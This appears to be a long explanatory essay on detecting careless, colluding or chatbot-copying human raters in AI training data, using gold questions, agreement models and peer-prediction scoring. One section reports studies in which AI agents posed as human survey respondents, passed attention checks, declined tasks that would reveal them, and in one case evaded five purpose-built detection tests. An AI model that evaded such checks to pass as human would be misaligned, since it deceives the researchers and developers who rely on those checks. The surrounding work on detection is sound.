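The opening quiz is an entry test. It can use the same items as the later checks, but raters know they are being tested, and a good result doesn't show how hard they will work a week later.

An attention check replaces the question with an instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Passing requires reading but no skill at the labelling task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, excluded one rater who passed the checks but barely agreed with the other raters about which comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance). It also excluded a rater who followed only two of the three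 instructions and so missed the 80% pass mark. With three checks, that pass mark allows no mistakes, so a careful rater who slips on one check in twenty would fail 14% of the time.

Gold questions can also train raters. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises job owners to write a clear reason for each correct answer. But telling raters that they got a gold question wrong reveals which item was gold. Appen also offers "secret" test questions, which don't affect a rater's score or trigger a warning. These should be harder to spot, but they don't remove anyone automatically, and the job owner has to review the results by hand.

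Many researchers who collect human judgements report no such checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate long AI-written texts, found that only 6% of papers described filtering their data with attention checks or similar steps.

### How many gold questions are enough

Suppose a developer uses ten yes/no gold questions and requires eight correct answers. A rater who is right with probability p gets exactly k of n questions right with probability

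C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. For a random clicker, p is 0.5 and all 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Of these, 45 have eight right answers, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the clicker passes 56 times in 1,024, or 5.5% of the time. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.930, and so fails 7.0% of the time.

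The table repeats the calculation for thirty questions and for a lower pass mark. The last column is for the careful raters in the panel of five, who are right 80% of the time.

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Random clicker passes | Rater who is right 90% of the time fails | Rater who is right 80% of the time fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 17.2% | 1.3% | 12.1% |
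| 30 | 24 | 0.07% | 2.6% | 39.3% |
| 30 | 21 | 2.1% | under 0.1% | 6.1% |

Extra questions help only if the pass mark lies between the accuracy of the raters the developer wants to keep and that of the raters it wants to remove. An 80% pass mark is useless for judging raters who are right 80% of the time, and tripling the number of questions makes slightly more of them fail.

The share of rejected raters who are honest depends on how many raters click at random. If a fifth of them do and the rest are right 90% of the time, the ten-question test with a pass mark of eight cuts the share of random clickers from 20% to about 1.4%, but 23% of the raters it rejects are honest. If only one rater in twenty clicks at random, most of the rejected raters are honest.

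Multiple accounts also weaken the test. If the trader who complained of 40 blocked accounts had clicked randomly through this test on each of them, there would have been an 89% chance of at least one passing.

Asking each rater thirty gold questions is expensive. At ten minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, each answer costs $2.50, so the twenty extra questions cost $50 per rater, or $15,000 for a project with 300 raters, before counting the expert's time. It is also impractical for short jobs. NVIDIA's dataset kept an average of about 19 labels per rater, so thirty gold questions per rater would have outnumbered the labels it kept. When raters do so little work, a developer could pool their results by vendor, which might expose a bad group but not a bad individual.

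All of this assumes that a rater's effort is fixed. But a rater who knows the pass mark can ease off until they expect to score just above it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a developer that pays a bonus for passing. To prevent easing off, the developer has to set the mark close to the score that the desired effort would produce, so even diligent raters sometimes miss it. This uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed. Going from ten questions to thirty would roughly halve it.

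### Why a gold set is hard to design

Checco and colleagues list the requirements for gold questions from earlier research. The questions need undisputed answers and should look like ordinary items. The right answers should be spread evenly over the options, and a rater should rarely see the same question twice. The set also has to be small, because experts are expensive and the answers add nothing to the dataset.

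The rule about even spread helps catch a rater who always answers "no". If one response in five contains an error and a ten-question gold set has the same proportion, this rater scores eight and passes. With five "yes" and five "no" questions, the rater scores five and fails. But a set in which half of the responses contain errors no longer resembles the ordinary work.

Keeping costs down conflicts with all the other requirements, most of all the need to avoid repeating gold questions. Checco and colleagues consider a job with 2,000 ordinary items, each labelled by three people, and 100 gold questions. If every rater takes the ten-question quiz and then completes three pages, each answers 27 ordinary items and 13 gold questions, so the job needs about 222 raters. Each ordinary item then appears three times, while each gold question appears about 29 times. For each gold question to appear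 as rarely as an ordinary item, the developer would need nearly 1,000 gold questions.

### Raters who pool what they see

Raters can notice this repetition only by comparing notes, because the platform never shows anyone the same gold question twice. Checco and colleagues showed that software could identify likely gold questions from how often they recur among colluding raters, even when their wording and design offer no clues.

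The team first simulated the effect using records of two real jobs, assuming that every worker colluded and attended only to the questions the software flagged. Average accuracy stayed above the 70% workers needed to remain in the job. In the larger job, with 76,183 labels, workers saved about half their time. In the other, they could finish in a fifth of the usual time under some conditions. If only a tenth of the workers had colluded, they would have saved almost no time.

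Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In a second experiment, 244 workers classified customer reviews of shoes and clothes, and one question in five was gold. When a tool flagged every gold question, average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, and workers took about as long per page as those without the tool. They spent more time on the flagged questions but did no worse on the others. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the checks were may have reduced stress. When the tool missed some gold questions and gave uncertain results for others, workers' accuracy and speed were no different than without it.

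This is encouraging but weak evidence about workers who cheat. The workers knew they were in an experiment and that the people who set the task had supplied the tool. Someone who secretly installs such a tool to save time may use it as the simulation assumed. The study did not test whether workers would adopt one on their own.

The countermeasures they tested were expensive or ineffective. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% delayed their recognition but would have added an estimated 54% to the job's cost. Collecting more labels for each ordinary item seemed to help little. Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference.

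Keeping the same raters for longer looks more promising, because every newcomer has to take the quiz, which uses up gold questions. The team also recommends generating fresh gold questions automatically, though designing them well takes work. A developer could look for raters who spend much less time on ordinary items than on gold ones, but this might penalise honest people who take extra care when they recognise a test.

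### Raters who behave differently on gold questions

A gold score is useful only if raters treat gold questions and ordinary items alike. Gold questions catch random clickers so well because random clickers answer both the same way. The score is not useful for colluders who recognise the gold questions and treat them differently, or for account owners who let a skilled friend take the quiz.

A rater who sabotages only one subject can pass gold questions without recognising them. Suppose a rater answers honestly except about one medicine, which comes up in 1% of items. If the developer draws thirty gold questions at random from the same kinds of items, the chance that at least one concerns the medicine is only 26%. Even then, one wrong answer would look like an honest mistake. The developer could add gold questions about subjects that seem at risk, but would have to guess which one the saboteur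 is targeting.

Raters who secretly copy from a chatbot can defeat the purpose of the test even if they treat every item alike. If passing requires at least eight correct answers out of ten, a copier whose chatbot is right 95% of the time has a 98.8% chance of passing, compared with 67.8% for an honest rater who is right 80% of the time. If a fifth of the raters copy and the rest are honest raters with that accuracy, copiers make up 27% of those who pass.

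### AI agents and attention checks

Attention checks are even easier for an AI system, because language models follow simple written instructions well. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that filled in surveys as an invented person. The agent used o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is now far from the strongest available. Westwood tested it 300 times on each of twenty attention checks from published research, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

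The agent Westwood tested also passed checks designed to catch dishonest people or AI, never claiming to have visited the moon or been elected president. When Westwood set tasks easy for AI and hard for people, such as quoting the American constitution exactly, the agent declined 97.7% of the time. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, later found that even small open models passed the attention checks in a test survey every time.

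Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the danger to surveys and conflated distinct risks. (One of the team works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

The best follow-up so far, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), supports part of each position. It tried twelve tests on AI agents and 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests caught almost nobody, human or AI. Others wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people, so a researcher relying on them would have mistaken many humans for machines. Five tests worked well, together flagging every commercial agent that had simple instructions and only 2.4% of the people. On online platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of these five.

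The most effective of these tests examined how respondents typed. The others included instructions that only a machine would detect and questions that few people could answer. Unlike ordinary attention checks, these tests did not depend on AI being worse than people at reading or reasoning.

An expert who knew all five tests built an agent that escaped detection, although it did not attempt one of the tests, for legal reasons. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents would lose money. That is less reassuring for AI training, where 22.5 minutes of work would earn about $13 at $35 an hour, the rate advertised for some rater accounts.

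The cost of running agents may also fall. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, three of which ran on the team's own computer for little more than the price of electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished the agents from people better than timing or ratings did.

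These results don't fully apply to preference labels, because the typing test can't check a rater who only clicks on a response. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot to help with their own answers. A rater who reads a chatbot's verdict in another window and then clicks the matching response would be even harder to detect.

### Gold questions for preferences

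Preference questions often have no correct answer to check labels against. Suppose a developer marks the more popular response in each pair as correct, but only 60% of people prefer it. If raters' tastes vary independently from pair to pair, a rater who honestly reports their own taste would have an 83% chance of failing a ten-question test that requires eight correct answers.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing pairs that nearly everyone agrees on and that look like ordinary ones. To find candidates, they pick the pairs where a reward model is most confident about which response people will prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest that experts then remove any doubtful pairs.

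An experiment with 90 raters on Prolific compared gold questions with attention checks. Raters who answered every gold question correctly did better on the ordinary items than those who missed at least one. This gap was wider than the gap between raters who passed the attention checks and those who failed, so the gold questions were better at identifying good raters. With so few participants, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

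Near-unanimous pairs are also easy. A rater who skims and notices only glaring differences could pass the check, then guess on the close comparisons, where human judgement is most useful. The reward model may also be confidently wrong. If it has learned to favour long answers, some gold questions could reward that bias, and a rater who rightly prefers a short answer would look careless. Expert screening of the questions helps only if the experts don't share the bias.

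A developer can check annotators' attention without deciding which preference is right by adding a factual question to the task. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, twelve students and researchers compared pairs of responses that contained the same advertisement in different places. They also had to say in which response the advertisement appeared earlier and submit its text. Records that failed this check were redone.

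Checco and colleagues cite an older version of this idea, in which answering the factual part correctly should take as much effort as doing the whole task. A rater who has read both responses closely saves little by choosing between them at random. But a rater with a chatbot can have it both answer the factual question and choose the response.

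## Inferring reliability from agreement between raters

When gold questions are impractical, a developer who collects several labels for each item can compare raters with one another. Careful raters tend to agree more often than random clickers do, and an agreement model uses these patterns to estimate both the true answers and each rater's reliability.

### Majority vote and Cohen's kappa

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, so it wastes information when some raters are much better than others. To find the better ones, a developer might start by counting how often two raters agree.

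The agreement rate can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose one response in five contains an error, and raters are asked whether each response has one. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of responses. A careful rater also agrees 68% of the time with someone who always answers "no", because the careful rater answers "no" for 68% of responses.

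Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters answered at random, each keeping their usual proportions of "yes" and "no". The careful raters each say "yes" 32% of the time, so pₑ is 0.32² + 0.68², or 0.565, and κ is 0.26. For the careful rater and the one who always answers "no", pₑ equals pₒ, so κ is 0.

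Kappa depends on the items as well as the raters. If half of the responses contained errors, the same two careful raters would still agree 68% of the time, but their κ would be 0.36. This makes a fixed pass mark hard to justify. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement and report that nobody has established what a good score is.

A high kappa shows that raters' labels are consistent, but the labels can still be wrong. For example, five raters who all copy the same chatbot's answers have a kappa of 1. Most of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed aimed for high agreement, partly because outsiders expected it, though several acknowledged that it did not guarantee correct labels.

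### The Dawid-Skene model

Statisticians met the same problem in medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual error rates in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. If a developer knew the right answers, it could easily work out how accurate each rater is, and if it knew how accurate the raters are, it could work out the most likely answers. The method starts with a guess and alternates between the two. For a yes/no question, Raykar and Yu set out the steps as follows:

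1. Guess the answers. If four of five raters say "yes" to an item, give "yes" a probability of 80%.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth and estimate each rater's confusion matrix, along with how common "yes" is overall.
3. Re-estimate the answer to each item, giving more weight to raters whose matrices are more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 can overrule the majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says "yes", and two raters who are each right 60% of the time say "no". The chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the true answer is "yes", and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is "no". If both answers are equally common, the odds for "yes" are therefore 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If only one item in five is a true "yes", the odds fall to 1 to 1.

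By the same arithmetic, the 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters but not six. A vote from someone who clicks at random has no weight, and a vote from someone who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the opposite answer. Weighting votes this way can make sabotage harmless. When two of the five raters give the opposite of their own judgements, the majority is right only 65.4% of the time. With enough labels, the model learns to flip those two raters' answers back, and accuracy returns to 94.2%.

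It may seem surprising that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. For raters who err independently and are equally good on both kinds of item, let c be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1. Two raters then agree with probability

(1 + c₁ × c₂) / 2

Suppose one rater is 90% accurate and two others are each 60% accurate. If c is twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, the first rater has a c of 0.8 and the others have a c of 0.2. The first agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. A developer who sees only these three agreement rates can solve for the three accuracies. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two raters' c values, which is 0.16 for each pair that includes the first rater and 0.04 for the other pair. The first rater's c² is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, which gives a c of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%.

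These estimates need a lot of data. Even if the correct answers were known, the 19 or so labels per rater in NVIDIA's dataset would give the accuracy of a rater who is right 80% of the time only to within about 18 percentage points. The basic model also treats each rater as equally reliable on every subject, so a saboteur who mislabels only the items about one medicine keeps most of their influence on those items.

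### Models that look for spammers

Later models include assumptions about how spammers behave. Raykar and Yu assume that each rater's answers are unrelated to the truth unless the data show otherwise. Their algorithm drops the raters whose answers still seem unrelated, re-estimates the correct answers from the remaining raters, and repeats. In their tests, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and relied on far fewer raters.

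MACE, a model from 2013, assumes that a rater either gives the true answer or spams, and that each rater has their own habits when spamming. It estimates how often each rater spams. Someone who gives the true answer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses evenly between "yes" and "no" is right 80% of the time overall. MACE can describe a rater who always answers "no", but not one who is reliably wrong, because it assumes that raters are right whenever they aren't spamming. Unlike the Dawid-Skene model, it therefore cannot reverse a saboteur's answers.

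Fleisig and colleagues tested MACE and two methods based on agreement, including average kappa, on their two datasets with known spammers. In the dataset on harmful language, 85% of raters were not spammers, so removing nobody would classify 85% of raters correctly. MACE and kappa beat that figure only when they removed fewer than a tenth of the raters. In the survey of Mechanical Turk workers, no method ever beat removing nobody.

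All three methods caught artificial spammers who clicked at random, but real spammers are rarely that random. When Fleisig and colleagues added spammers who always gave the most common answer, MACE caught all of them in the first dataset but did worse than removing nobody in the second, and the other two methods failed in both. They recommend removing less than 5% of raters on the basis of their labels. That limits the harm to honest raters but would leave most of the spammers in both datasets.

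Both datasets concern opinions, so the methods may work better on questions with definite answers. The spammer labels also came from the original researchers' checks, which could be wrong about some people.

### When raters share a source

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters err independently given the true answer. Copying breaks this assumption and leads the model to overestimate the copiers' reliability.

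Suppose three of the five raters copy one chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Their answer wins every initial vote, so when the model compares each rater with those votes, the copiers look the most accurate. After a few rounds, their estimated accuracy is 100%. The other two raters, who do the work themselves, agree with the chatbot 68% of the time, so the model estimates their accuracy at 68% instead of 80%. The final answers are right 80% of the time, but the model assigns them a probability near 100%. A developer who then dismissed the raters with the lowest estimated accuracy would dismiss the two honest ones.

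Even two raters who copy a chatbot can determine the model's final answers for a panel of five. With two copiers, a simple majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if "yes" and "no" are equally common and the same five people label many questions, the model's estimate of the copiers' accuracy rises from 81% in the first round to 91% in the second and 97% in the third, and it ends at 100%. This happens because the model treats the raters as independent, and two independent raters would almost never agree on everything unless both were nearly perfect. The model's final answers are then the same as the chatbot's, and they are less accurate than a majority vote.

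Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that adding raters does not always help. In their example, every judge is better than chance, but all of them sometimes shift to the wrong answer together. A method that assumes the judges are independent keeps making a fixed share of errors no matter how many judges vote, while the best possible method makes almost none.

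The better method treats the pattern of agreement as evidence. In another of their examples, judges all vote the same way when the true answer is "yes", with "yes" and "no" votes equally likely, and split evenly when the true answer is "no". A unanimous "no" is then strong evidence for "yes". Any single vote is uninformative, so the votes provide no evidence under a model that assumes they are independent.

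To capture such patterns, Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges to the usual weighted vote:

log-odds of "yes" = b + Σ aⱼvⱼ + Σ bⱼₖvⱼvₖ

Here vⱼ is 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, aⱼ is that judge's weight, and bⱼₖ is the adjustment when j and k both vote "yes". If the judges' tendency to agree is the same whatever the true answer, the bⱼₖ terms drop out and only the weights need correcting. The method outperformed the older ones on three real datasets.

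Those tests used six AI judges, which form only 15 pairs. A project with 300 human raters has 44,850 pairs, and most might have few or no items in common. A developer could more realistically count any group that agrees suspiciously often as one voter. With three copiers and two honest raters, that would leave three independent votes and raise accuracy from 80% to 89.6%.

### When most raters are wrong together

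The model also works only if most raters are better than chance. In the calculation with three raters, c² was 0.64, so c could be −0.8 equally as well as 0.8. Raters who are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time produce the same rates of agreement as raters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Starting from a majority vote means assuming that the raters resemble the second set.

Suppose that three of the five raters reverse their own judgements and two are honest. Raters in the same group agree with each other 68% of the time, and raters in different groups agree 32% of the time. These rates would be the same if the three were honest and the two reversed their judgements. The model treats the larger group as reliable and reverses the honest raters' answers. A simple majority vote would be right 34.6% of the time, but the model is right only 5.8% of the time.

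More labels from the same people would only make the model more confident, so the developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a small set of trusted answers.

### The objection that disagreement is not error

Everything so far assumes that each item has one right answer. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling in *The Consensus Trap* and argue that this assumption does serious harm. They argue that majority votes silence minorities, and that statistical models make this worse by treating people as "noisy sensors" whose differences should be filtered out. They also argue that high agreement scores reward developers for removing dissenting raters or labels.

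Suppose raters label items as offensive or not offensive. Most raters share one view of what counts as offensive, a minority holds another, and the two views give opposite answers on half of the items. A minority rater who reads everything and applies that view without error will match the majority answer half of the time. Someone who clicks at random will also match it about half of the time, so the rate of agreement with the majority can't distinguish the careful rater from the random one.

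The choice of raters can change the outcome. Munir and colleagues cite a study of online toxicity in which changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14% of verdicts. They also cite work on conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71%. Careless raters disagree too, so neither figure measures how much of the disagreement comes from sincere differences.

Majority votes also distort preference data, even when no raters are removed. If 60% of people prefer Response A, its lead in log-odds should be 0.41. But a majority of five randomly chosen people will favour A 68.3% of the time, so a reward model trained on these majority votes would learn a lead of 0.77. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a similar problem with the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates a single true answer and so removes the spread of opinion that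 some training methods need. The problem appeared in both sparse and dense datasets, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain it.

The objection is convincing for questions about harm, tone or preference, but weak for factual ones, such as whether a response misstates a date. Even where it is convincing, keeping every label is only a partial solution, because it keeps spam as well as real disagreement.

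### Separating opinion from carelessness

A developer can distinguish a dissenter from a random clicker by asking the same questions twice. Suppose the developer has a rater relabel 20 yes/no items after a few weeks, and the rater passes if at least 16 answers match. A random clicker would pass 0.6% of the time, and a dissenter who repeats nine answers in ten would pass 96% of the time. At $2.50 per label, the test costs $50 per rater.

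Few researchers check whether raters give the same labels when shown the same items again. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a check. There is no agreed standard for how long to wait before repeating the items, and a rater with a good memory could repeat a careless answer. The check also misses raters who are consistent for the wrong reason. A spammer who always answers "no" would match on every item, and someone who asked the same chatbot both times would probably match on most.

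Chew and colleagues analysed a richer version of this test, in which four people labelled 500 items for whether one sentence followed from another and explained their choices. Two months later they judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus as labels on other items, but this figure is partly circular because the team identified ambiguous items from the labelling patterns. Stronger evidence is that raters were less likely to reject their own earlier answers on ambiguous items than on others, which suggests that much of the disagreement reflected considered judgement.

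A developer can also model groups of raters separately. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a separate true answer for each group, so a rater who disagrees with the overall majority but agrees with their own group no longer looks incompetent. In a simulation, 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, supplied five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups' opinions diverged, older models became worse at recovering the minority's views, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

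However, the simulation favored the model because the simulated spammers answered at random, unlike many real ones, and everyone in a group held the same opinion. The developer also has to know which group each rater belongs to, and rented accounts make that information unreliable.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree rather than by personal details. But raters who copy one chatbot agree with each other more than any sincere minority does, so this method could misclassify them as a community with its own point of view. Chew and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own analysis, since two raters may agree consistently because they share a perspective or because they learned the same shortcut.

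## Scoring raters when no answers are known

An agreement model estimates how reliable raters are, while peer prediction is meant to give them a reason to be reliable. It scores each rater by how much information their answers share with other raters' answers, and a developer can base pay on the score or use it to decide whose work to check. The score is designed to be highest, on average, when the rater does the task and reports honestly, even though nobody knows the right answer.

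### From matching to predicting

The simplest score is the share of questions on which a rater agrees with a peer, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement. It penalizes raters who honestly report an unusual judgment, because a peer is less likely to agree with them.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), with product reviews in mind. In one of their examples, half of all products are good and please 85% of buyers, while the other half please 45%. A disappointed buyer should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased. If the site pays reviewers for matching the next review, this buyer can expect to earn more by claiming to be pleased.

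Their remedy is to treat each review as a forecast of the next one. If a reviewer reports disappointment, the site calculates a 54% chance that the next reviewer will report being pleased. If the reviewer reports being pleased, the figure is 71%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what the next reviewer actually reports. The disappointed buyer can then expect −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one, as long as the next reviewer is honest. (The site can add a constant to make the payments positive.)

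This method has two weaknesses. The site must know all these percentages in advance, and honesty is not the only stable arrangement. If every reviewer always claims to be pleased, each scores −0.34 without having to try the product, which is higher than the −0.63 that honest reviewers average.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) largely removed both weaknesses for yes/no questions by giving each rater several items. Raters who always give the same answer will agree even when they are judging different items, so the method subtracts agreement between answers to different items from the score. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that every rater then earns the most in the stable arrangement where everyone makes an effort and reports honestly.

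### Correlated agreement on five responses

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to questions with any number of possible answers and called the result correlated agreement. For yes/no questions it works like the earlier score. Suppose two raters say whether each of five responses contains a factual error:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 |
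|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Rater B | yes | no | no | no | no |

They match on four of the five responses, or 0.8. Now pair each of A's answers with each of B's answers to a *different* response. Of these 20 pairs, ten match: one pair of "yes" answers and nine pairs of "no" answers. The score is

0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

If A had answered "no" to everything, A would have matched B on four of the five responses. But A would also have matched B in 16 of the 20 mixed pairs, so the score would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If both raters always answer "no", they match everywhere and score 1 − 1 = 0. A constant answer scores zero because B is as likely to match it on the same response as on a different one. Random clicking scores zero on average for the same reason.

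Suppose one in five responses contains an error, and two careful raters each judge 80% of responses correctly. Their answers match 68% of the time on the same item and 56.5% of the time on different items. Their average score is the difference, 0.115, which is also the numerator of Cohen's kappa. A rater who clicks through a ten-minute comparison saves $2.25 of effort, so a developer would have to pay about $20 per point to outweigh that saving.

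Pay would also be erratic. The published mechanism draws the mixed pairs at random, so one unlucky draw could cost a rater $20. With about 19 labels per rater, as in NVIDIA's dataset, a careful rater would have more than a one-in-four chance of earning nothing or losing money. Averaging over all mixed pairs, as in the table, would roughly halve that risk.

With more than two possible answers, the mechanism also has to decide which answers count as matching. For answers h and l, it calculates

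Δ(h, l) = P(A answers h and B answers l on the same item) − P(A answers h) × P(B answers l)

and counts h and l as a match if Δ is positive, meaning that they occur together more often than chance would produce. On a five-point scale, a 1 from one rater may then match a 2 from another. If only identical answers counted, raters could earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever they thought an item deserved a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this problem in 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another. Scoring only identical answers was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. NVIDIA's six-step preference scale might well have the same problem.

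### Why copying a chatbot pays better than honest work

Correlated agreement rewards two raters whenever their answers vary with the item in the same way, so it also rewards copying from a chatbot. Two raters who copy the same chatbot match on every item. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, they match in 56.5% of mixed pairs, so they score 1 − 0.565 = 0.435, almost four times as much as two careful raters. If only one rater copies and the other is careful, the copier scores 0.115, the same as a careful rater would, with far less work.

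If three of the five raters copy, each copier's average score against the other four raters is 0.275, while each honest rater's is 0.115. A developer who paid raters by this score would therefore pay the copiers more than the honest raters.

### Scoring what the chatbot could not have supplied

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the developer also ask a chatbot the questions. The developer groups the items by the chatbot's answer and compares raters only within each group. In the group where the chatbot answered "yes", a rater who copied it also answered "yes" to every item, and so scores zero, as anyone who gives a constant answer does. Raters still get credit for agreeing when they noticed something the chatbot missed.

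For raters i and j and a chatbot answer k, the formula becomes

Δ(h, l, k) = P(i answers h and j answers l | chatbot answers k) − P(i answers h | chatbot answers k) × P(j answers l | chatbot answers k)

As before, two answers match if Δ is positive. Rater i gains a point on an item if their answer matches j's answer to that item, and loses a point if it matches j's answer to another item from the same group. The developer averages these scores within each group and weights each group by its share of the items.

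In the running example, the two methods give these average scores when the developer's chatbot gives exactly the answers that the copiers submit:

| Pair of raters | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| One careful rater, one copier | 0.115 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.435 | 0 |
| One rater who always says "no", any partner | 0 | 0 |

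Real chatbots are less consistent. If the chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of reversing its usual answer each time someone asks it, the developer's copy of its answers no longer accounts for everything the copiers share. Copiers who were always scored against each other would get 0.109, while two careful raters would get 0.097, so copying would again have a slight advantage.

Zhang and colleagues therefore prove two results, one under a stronger assumption than the other. The stronger assumption requires that, once the developer knows its own chatbot's answer, a copier's AI answer adds almost no information about the truth. It also requires that two copiers' AI answers be almost independent of each other, given the truth and the developer's chatbot answer. Under this assumption, no way of cheating can beat honest work by more than a small margin.

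The weak assumption requires only that, within the groups, two honest raters have more in common than either two copiers or a copier and an honest rater do. This is enough to make honesty the best choice against what the paper calls naive strategies, in which a rater works honestly on some items and guesses or copies on the rest.

### Tests with five models

The team tested both assumptions on two sets of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other contained 10,461 comparisons of two AI responses. Two ordinary raters and two experts, all from Prolific, marked each comparison on a five-point scale. The responses came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral, each of which answered every question three times.

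The strong assumption failed. Even when all three answers came from the same model, two of them usually had something in common that the third did not account for. The weak assumption held in every comparison except GPT-4 on the preference data, provided that the developer used the same model as the copiers. The paper measures what two sets of answers share by adding up the absolute values of Δ. In the exception, two sets of GPT-4 answers shared 0.256, against 0.225 for two people. (The paper equates this sum with the honest raters' expected score, which is half the sum, but this does not affect the comparisons.) The exception is awkward because it involves the most capable model tested and the labels most like those that train reward models.

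To test detection, the team replaced some of the real raters with three kinds of simulated cheater: some copied an AI model on every item, some answered at random, and some gave the most common answer 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the raters. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater when the copiers used GPT-4. A method no better than chance would score 0.5. The figure in brackets marks the worst tenth of trials.

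| Labels | Output agreement | Dawid-Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The conditioned version was only slightly better than correlated agreement for the first three kinds of label, but much better for preferences. It was better there even though GPT-4 did not satisfy the weak assumption for preferences, probably because copiers were a minority and the method mostly scored them against real raters.

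An average of 0.85 is still too low for automatic dismissals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters cheat, and the scores of cheaters and honest raters follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that flags 5% of the honest raters would then flag 45 of them and catch about 43 cheaters. Some of the real raters in the experiment scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these people may have had unusually hard items, or may have been cheating themselves.

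The older methods sometimes did better. On the preference data, the Dawid-Skene model reached 0.96 against copiers of GPT-3.5 and 0.97 against copiers of Phi, while the conditioned version reached 0.91 and 0.93. GPT-3.5's and Phi's choices may have differed so much from people's that their copiers were easy to detect without conditioning. If so, conditioning helps most when the chatbot judges much as people do, and today's models probably judge more like people than the ones in the experiment did.

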